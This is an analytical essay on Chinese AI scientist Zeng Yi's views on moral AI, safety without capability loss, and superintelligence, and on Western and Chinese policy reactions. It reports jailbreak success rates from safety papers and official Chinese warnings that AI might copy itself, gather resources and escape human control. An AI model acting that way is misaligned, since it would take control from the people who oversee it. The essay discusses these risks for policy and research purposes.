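He takes the moral theory from Wang Yangming's "four-sentence teaching". In the version on Zeng's slides, the mind in itself has neither good nor evil; good and evil appear when intentions form; conscience distinguishes them; and moral knowing means doing good and eliminating evil. At the Sanders panel, Zeng applied this to AI. He argued that a model has no good or evil before training and that human data introduces both. In his view, current AI cannot truly tell them apart because it only processes information, and the final challenge is a superintelligence that does good.

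The comparison holds for the first two sentences but is weaker after that. Wang thought moral knowledge was innate, so a person only has to recover it and act on it. An untrained network has no conscience to recover, so engineers would have to build one. Zeng's slides propose doing this in stages: self-perception, telling oneself from others, empathy, altruism, moral intuition, and finally moral reasoning and decisions. His laboratory has worked on some of the early stages. It published a model of mirror self-recognition for robots in 2017 and a robot version of the rubber hand illusion (in which people come to feel that a fake hand is their own) in 2023. In the slides, Zeng describes the altruistic behaviour so far as "very initial".

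Krueger drew the opposite lesson from the same comparison with animals. He told the panel that people have driven many species extinct, often because some project mattered more to them than the animals' habitat. He thought extinction was the most likely outcome for humans if anyone built superintelligence with present technology, because researchers understand so little about how to give AI the right goals. Zeng "respectfully" disagreed, saying that Krueger was describing people as they are now and that human values could become much better.

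This reply doesn't fully answer Krueger's point. Zeng assumes that kindness passes from people to AI, which follows from his view of AI as a mirror. But Krueger's superintelligence would threaten people even without a bad example to follow if it had different goals and needed the same land and energy. Even if the mirror view is right, models learn largely from existing text, so kinder people would change the data slowly. Krueger guessed that superintelligence might take about five years and said he would be surprised if it took twenty. Zeng concedes in his own slides that human minds evolve much more slowly than AI could.

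They were closer on what to do. Krueger agreed that a future with AI could be very good and said that society needed more time. Zeng also wants time, and he signed the 2025 call for a halt to superintelligence. In his session with Krueger, he also hoped for a "scientific breakthrough that creates a super altruistic AI". That hope is compatible with a halt if developers first stop building superintelligence, then study moral AI in small, controllable systems, and go further only when there is good evidence that it works.

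But he has not said where harmless research on moral AI ends and work on superintelligence begins. His list of ingredients for future AI includes self-models and the ability to evolve, which could make a system more autonomous as well as kinder. His view of control is also unsettled. Guancha reported that at the World Peace Forum he insisted people have a responsibility to control AI, but in the symbiotic society AI is a partner. The two views are compatible if AI is a tool now and a partner later. Tegmark gave the panel a reason to be wary of that second stage when he said that groups have usually fared badly once they had no influence and nobody needed them.

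### Safety need not cost capability

In his Guangming Online interview in Wuzhen, Zeng rejected the common idea that countries must balance development against safety. The Confucian philosopher Mencius wrote that when he could not have both fish and bear's paw, he would choose the bear's paw. Zeng said that with AI safety, one can have both. He said research had already proved that a model can be highly safe with no real loss in its ability to solve problems.

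The interview credits this to work by Zeng and his team but gives no paper, model or number, so his exact evidence is hard to check. Other research bears on the claim, including *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models for safety. It defines the "safety tax" as the drop in a model's score on reasoning tests after safety training, or R₀ − R₁, where R₀ is the score before training and R₁ is the score after. Zeng claims that this tax can be about zero.

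Safety training with ordinary methods often does weaken a model's reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that standard fine-tuning on safety examples made a 7-billion-parameter model safer but worse at reasoning. A modified method preserved more of the reasoning ability. On one dataset, it also lowered the rate of harmful answers to 4.8%, compared with 17.1% for the standard method. So part of the loss came from the training method and was avoidable.

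*SafeSteer* (2026) shows both how small the trade-off can be and when it grows. The table gives averages for two small models under the main method and a variant that made them even safer.

| Model and version | Successful attacks | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 2.73% | 71.31 |
| Qwen3-4B, *SafeSteer* | 0.97% | 71.13 |
| Qwen3-4B, variant | 0.76% | 70.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 4.40% | 68.53 |
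| Qwen2.5-7B, *SafeSteer* | 2.10% | 67.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, variant | 0.30% | 65.05 |

The main method lowered scores by less than one point in each case. For the larger model, the variant reduced successful attacks much further but lowered scores by about three and a half points, with the largest drop on a test of school-level mathematics. This supports a weaker version of Zeng's claim, that a model can be made a good deal safer with almost no loss in performance, though the last gains in safety may reduce performance more.

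*ReSI* is the most favourable evidence. Across four models, Zheng and colleagues reduced the average success rate of one difficult type of attack, which the models had not been trained on, from 86.01% to 31.45%. That is still far from "highly safe". The models largely kept their general abilities, though this varied by model and task, partly because the system searched through new versions and rejected any that became noticeably worse at following instructions or refused too many harmless requests.

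The most awkward evidence for Zeng's claim in Wuzhen that there need not be a trade-off between performance and safety comes from his own benchmark. In a paper nine months earlier, Tong and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3.2 with Speciale, a version its makers had optimised for long reasoning. On harmful content, attacks using standard jailbreak prompts succeeded 9.60% of the time against DeepSeek-V3.2 and 45.33% against Speciale. They call this "inverse degradation" and treat it as support for such a trade-off.

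The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because Speciale shows that pushing reasoning hard can damage safety, not that safety training must damage reasoning. Speciale was also safer than the original on the paper's tests of catastrophic and existential risk, giving unsafe answers 36.71% of the time, against 56.32% for the original. Still, a reader of the paper would expect a trade-off, and Zeng did not mention the paper's finding in Wuzhen.

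Test scores also leave out burdens that matter to companies. Zheng and colleagues point out that each new version of a model needs fresh safety training, which takes time and computing power even when no ability is lost. Zeng's proposals in Wuzhen would help with some of this. He said governments could help companies fix hazards as a public service, as well as warn about them, and countries could share information about serious incidents so that each doesn't have to reinvent the same guardrails.

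## How do Western observers read him?

Most of the Western argument about Zeng dates from spring 2026, when he joined the Sanders panel by video. Some observers took him as evidence that Chinese scientists also fear a catastrophe, and that the United States and China could therefore cooperate. Others saw him as a representative of the Chinese state. Reporting on China's AI policy supports a third view, that he is sincere but a poor guide to what Beijing will do.

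### The Sanders panel

Sanders wanted leading Chinese and American scientists to discuss AI because, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*, the people building it admit they may not be able to control it. Sources date the panel differently because of time zones. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (2026) puts it at 7 a.m. on 30 April in China, and Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) puts it on the evening of 29 April in Washington.

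The discussion lasted about 75 minutes, and Sanders streamed it live from the Capitol. The speakers were Max Tegmark, David Krueger, Zeng and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who chairs the national AI governance committee on which Zeng sits. All four agreed that Geoffrey Hinton was not exaggerating when he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%. Tegmark, who works at an American university, gave the most alarming estimate, saying he thought the risk of civilisational collapse was probably a lot higher than 20%. The audience was mostly congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*.

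Sanders defended his guest list by pointing to Donald Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping, due to take place in Beijing two weeks later. If Trump could sit down with Xi, he told reporters, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). He accepted that the two countries compete but didn't think this ruled out cooperation on safety. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) described his position as a break with both parties, which treat AI as a race against China. Xue told the panel that the race was an "inaccurate narrative", while Zeng didn't discuss the rivalry.

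On 11 May, three days before the summit, Sanders cited the panel's warnings in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. He asked Trump and Xi to let scientists freely share technical information and draw up "AI redlines", to ensure that models are safe and effective, and to work towards a treaty banning superintelligence. In September, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence and set up a federal agency to oversee advanced AI. Unlike a treaty, an American law on its own would not bind China, which bears on his critics' main worry that he would hand China the lead.

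### What the critics objected to

Much of the criticism came before Zeng spoke. In a post before the event, which Responsible Statecraft quotes, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Sanders for asking foreigners how Americans should regulate AI. He saw the main danger as "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Bessent objected to who would write the rules, so his criticism would apply to any foreign guest, however good the guest's arguments. It conflicts with Zeng's wish for a central UN role but doesn't address his claim that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe.

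Fox News also published an article before the panel, and named Zeng. It objected to "two Chinese Ministry of Science-linked officials" who favoured a larger Chinese role in writing global rules. It quoted Zeng's remark to TIME about being "highly involved in policymaking", but attributed it to "Li" and dated it to "last year", although TIME had published it in 2023. It accurately reported his position that China and the world need mandatory safety and ethics frameworks, and contrasted this with a freer American approach. That is a real policy disagreement, but the article did not discuss his reasons.

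Two of the people Fox quoted had more specific complaints. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said he respected Sanders's concerns but thought them overstated. He considered child safety a fair subject but objected to discussing such things with "foreign adversaries". Representative Pat Harrigan pointed out that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup, and had restricted its founders from leaving China during the review. His point is relevant to cooperation, though not to whether superintelligence is dangerous. A government that guards its AI companies so closely may not let foreigners inspect them.

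*The Washington Post* responded to the event with an editorial headlined "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous". As Pekingnology quotes it, the editorial said that Zeng and Xue "made the case for involving the United Nations to create guardrails" and argued against Sanders's approach to working with China. That summary fits Zeng's general position better than his remarks that evening. In the transcript, Zeng mentions the UN only to recall his Security Council briefing. Xue discussed UN mechanisms and called them fragmented, along with other international efforts.

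### Evidence that cooperation is possible

Sanders takes the most hopeful view of his guests. His May statement presented the American and Chinese scientists as one group with one warning. Tegmark seems to agree, and told the panel that it made no sense to leave AI companies unregulated because of China. Zeng gave this view some support when he said that he, Tegmark and Xue had all backed the 2025 statement on superintelligence. If so, the backers included the chair of China's national committee as well as one of its ordinary members. Cambridge researchers had already argued, in a 2020 paper with Zeng, that misunderstanding makes such cooperation look harder than it is.

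MIRI names Zeng in its July 2026 memo and sets his warnings beside statements by Xi and other Chinese leaders. The memo collects only promising quotations, so it isn't a balanced sample. One passage comes from a page on Zeng's views kept by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. In that passage, he says that "many people believe" superintelligence will compete with humans for resources and may endanger their survival. He was reporting a common belief, and the memo leaves out his hope for a superintelligence that is kind to people.

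More careful evidence comes from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language sources for *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). This network of existing institutions represents China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes and is separate from Zeng's Beijing-AISI. They concluded that the network's experts "appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic AI risks". Their executive summary highlights Xue, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the former diplomat Fu Ying, but not Zeng. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* and MIRI both list Zeng among the network's figures.

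Scientists don't negotiate for China, and Zeng's views were a poor guide to the Chinese position at the first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in 2024. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side sent foreign policy experts who wanted the US to lift its export controls.

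Singer, who writes about China in general, still thought talks had become more promising by May 2026. The Shanghai AI Lab had begun testing models for extreme risks, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who had briefed the Security Council alongside Zeng, said its results resembled his company's. Singer rejected both a trade of chips for safety promises and a "grand bargain" to end the competition, and recommended narrow discussions about how to test models, which is much less than the treaty Sanders wants. Trump and Xi have since agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). She doubts it will do much, because it would operate only after something had gone wrong, and because Beijing declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line during the 2023 spy-balloon dispute.

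### Sincere, but a poor guide to Beijing

Singer and his Carnegie colleagues also give the main reason to doubt that Zeng's views predict policy. They think the government's immediate priority is economic growth and that it backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in global discussions. The government could therefore promote sincere scientists abroad without adopting their advice at home.

Events in September 2026 fit this fairly well, though the reporting is about China in general and doesn't discuss Zeng. On 13 September, State Security Minister Chen Yixin published an essay on the dangers of AI. In *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, Rao (2026) reported that Chen listed six main risks, including a threat to the security of China's political regime, and that Beijing dismissed American calls to slow down. Chen also worried that advanced American models could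 endanger China's critical information infrastructure. These are fears for the Chinese state, and a government can hold them strongly without sharing Zeng's main fear, which is for humanity.

*Global Times*, the state newspaper that had printed Zeng's Security Council text in 2023, called Anthropic's proposals to slow AI development a "Cold War" tactic. According to a September column in Jewish World Review, such attacks reflect Chinese officials' fear that Washington will use AI safety to justify blacklists and export controls, as it has already used national security. Thorbecke reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, argued for speed on different grounds, saying that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel the risks that worry Americans. Zeng, by contrast, had told *People's Daily* in February that it was better "to slow down a bit".

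The summary of CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) contrasts a Chinese view of AI as "powerful but governable" with the American debate over whether it threatens humanity. Zeng also thinks that people can control today's AI if they keep the decisions for themselves. His view differs on superintelligence, which he thinks nobody knows how to govern.

But Chinese policy has also moved towards some of his concerns. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that a major Communist Party document of July 2024 called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, follows the official language from there:

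- In September 2024, a framework issued under the guidance of China's cyberspace regulator accepted that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control.
- In September 2025, the regulator added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. An expert commentary on its website later explained that the principle guards against threats to human survival and development.
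- In May 2026, new guidelines required developers of AI agents to be able to detect and block improper behaviour, and said that users should keep the final decision.
- In July 2026, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control".

Beijing published a third version of the framework in September 2026, the same month it rejected calls to slow down. According to Thorbecke, the document warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and urges vigilance about whether this could exceed human control. It is one of Beijing's clearest warnings about losing control. Zeng had warned the Security Council of extinction 14 months before the first version appeared, though the timing doesn't show that he influenced the wording. His views may therefore be reasonably useful for predicting which risks Chinese officials will discuss, but much less useful for predicting how far they will slow down.

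Some of his advice is easier for Beijing to accept than a call to slow down, because the government is pursuing growth. He told Guangming Online, for example, that making AI safer doesn't have to make it less capable.

### A scientist of the Chinese state

Suspicious observers start from the positions he holds. Townhall (2026), a conservative American website, calls Zeng and Xue "top Chinese AI officials" tied to the science ministry. Stoll, in *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, also names them and describes Sanders's partners as closely linked to the Communist Party. Zeng's tie to the ministry is real, and his biography at GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science and diplomacy, describes it in full. But he is an adviser, so calling him an "official" is misleading.

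The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* makes a larger accusation, that Beijing "appears to be orchestrating" a campaign against American data centres through Sanders. Zeng's remarks do not support this. He did not mention data centres on the panel, and he said that he was not against powerful AI. In March, a month before the event, Sanders had already announced his bill to halt data centre construction.

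A more serious case concerns Zeng's research. CSET, the Georgetown think tank, has studied for years how China might reach broadly capable AI. Its work concerns a national programme, not Zeng's motives. In *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*, Hannas and Chang (2021) described a state-backed plan to gain a "first-mover advantage" by modelling human cognition. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) identified brain-inspired AI as one of three Chinese routes to general AI, beside conventional machine learning and brain-computer interfaces. They attributed the first-mover advantage to AI's expected ability to produce better versions of itself, which would let the leader keep pulling ahead. They wanted the US to set up a "watchboard" to monitor the research.

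CSET's findings also make some of Zeng's safety work look more ambiguous. According to CSET's *Summary of "China's Cognitive AI Research"*, Chinese researchers are trying to reproduce human reasoning, common sense, awareness, emotion and motivation. Zeng wants to build self-perception and empathy into machines so that they will behave morally, but the same abilities could bring AI closer to AGI. Similarly, his complaint that language models lack real understanding is both a warning not to trust them and a reason to fund another kind of AI. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, examine Chinese criticism of this kind as part of a search for other paths to general AI.

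This is a good reason to ask what his laboratory is building, but a weaker reason to dismiss his warnings. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the same 2023 statement on extinction while building more capable systems than anything Zeng's group is known for. Zeng also tells Chinese newspaper readers to slow down, which would do little to help a campaign to slow only America. These points have limits, because signing a statement is easy and nobody can yet check whether a country is complying with a halt. Still, the case against superintelligence doesn't depend on trusting Zeng, and Krueger and Tegmark made it at least as strongly on the same evening.

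### Where he agrees with Beijing

The table compares Zeng's main positions with recent official ones. Several of the official statements come from MIRI's memo.

| Subject | Zeng | Chinese officials |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the UN | Central, with an international institution for AI | The same, though Beijing also proposes its own World AI Cooperation Organization |
| Racing | Opposes an AI race | Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in 2025 against "reckless competition" |
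| Control of AI | Humans must keep control now, but AI may later be a partner | AI must "always" remain under human control |
| Extinction | A risk in both the near and the long term | Loss of control, with survival mentioned in an expert commentary |
| Superintelligence | Halt development until it is safe | No comparable call, and a rejection of American calls to slow down |
| Export controls | Not raised on the Sanders panel | A major grievance |

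Zeng is closest to Beijing on international institutions, where his proposals could almost come from a Foreign Ministry paper. He goes well beyond it on extinction and on halting superintelligence. They also differ, less obviously, in the row on control, where Xi's "always" rules out Zeng's symbiotic society, in which people might give up their place at what he called "the top of the pyramid". This may be his least orthodox idea, but Western critics who treat him as a mouthpiece have overlooked it.

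He does not appear to have directly criticised a Chinese policy in public. On the panel he accused "the companies" of wanting people to believe that AI really understands, and hoped that nobody would build a "tech empire", but he named no firm. His benchmark is more pointed, because its published results include poor safety results for a model from DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies. His advice to slow down and his question about whether the government could warn companies of hazards both imply that something is missing, but blame no one.

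Scientists in China take a risk when they criticise the government, so Zeng's silence is weak evidence that he agrees with it. But he could have said a little more. When Sanders asked how China regulates AI, Xue, who is more senior than Zeng, said that its system "still has weaknesses and problems here and there". Zeng later returned to the subject to praise the new rules protecting children.
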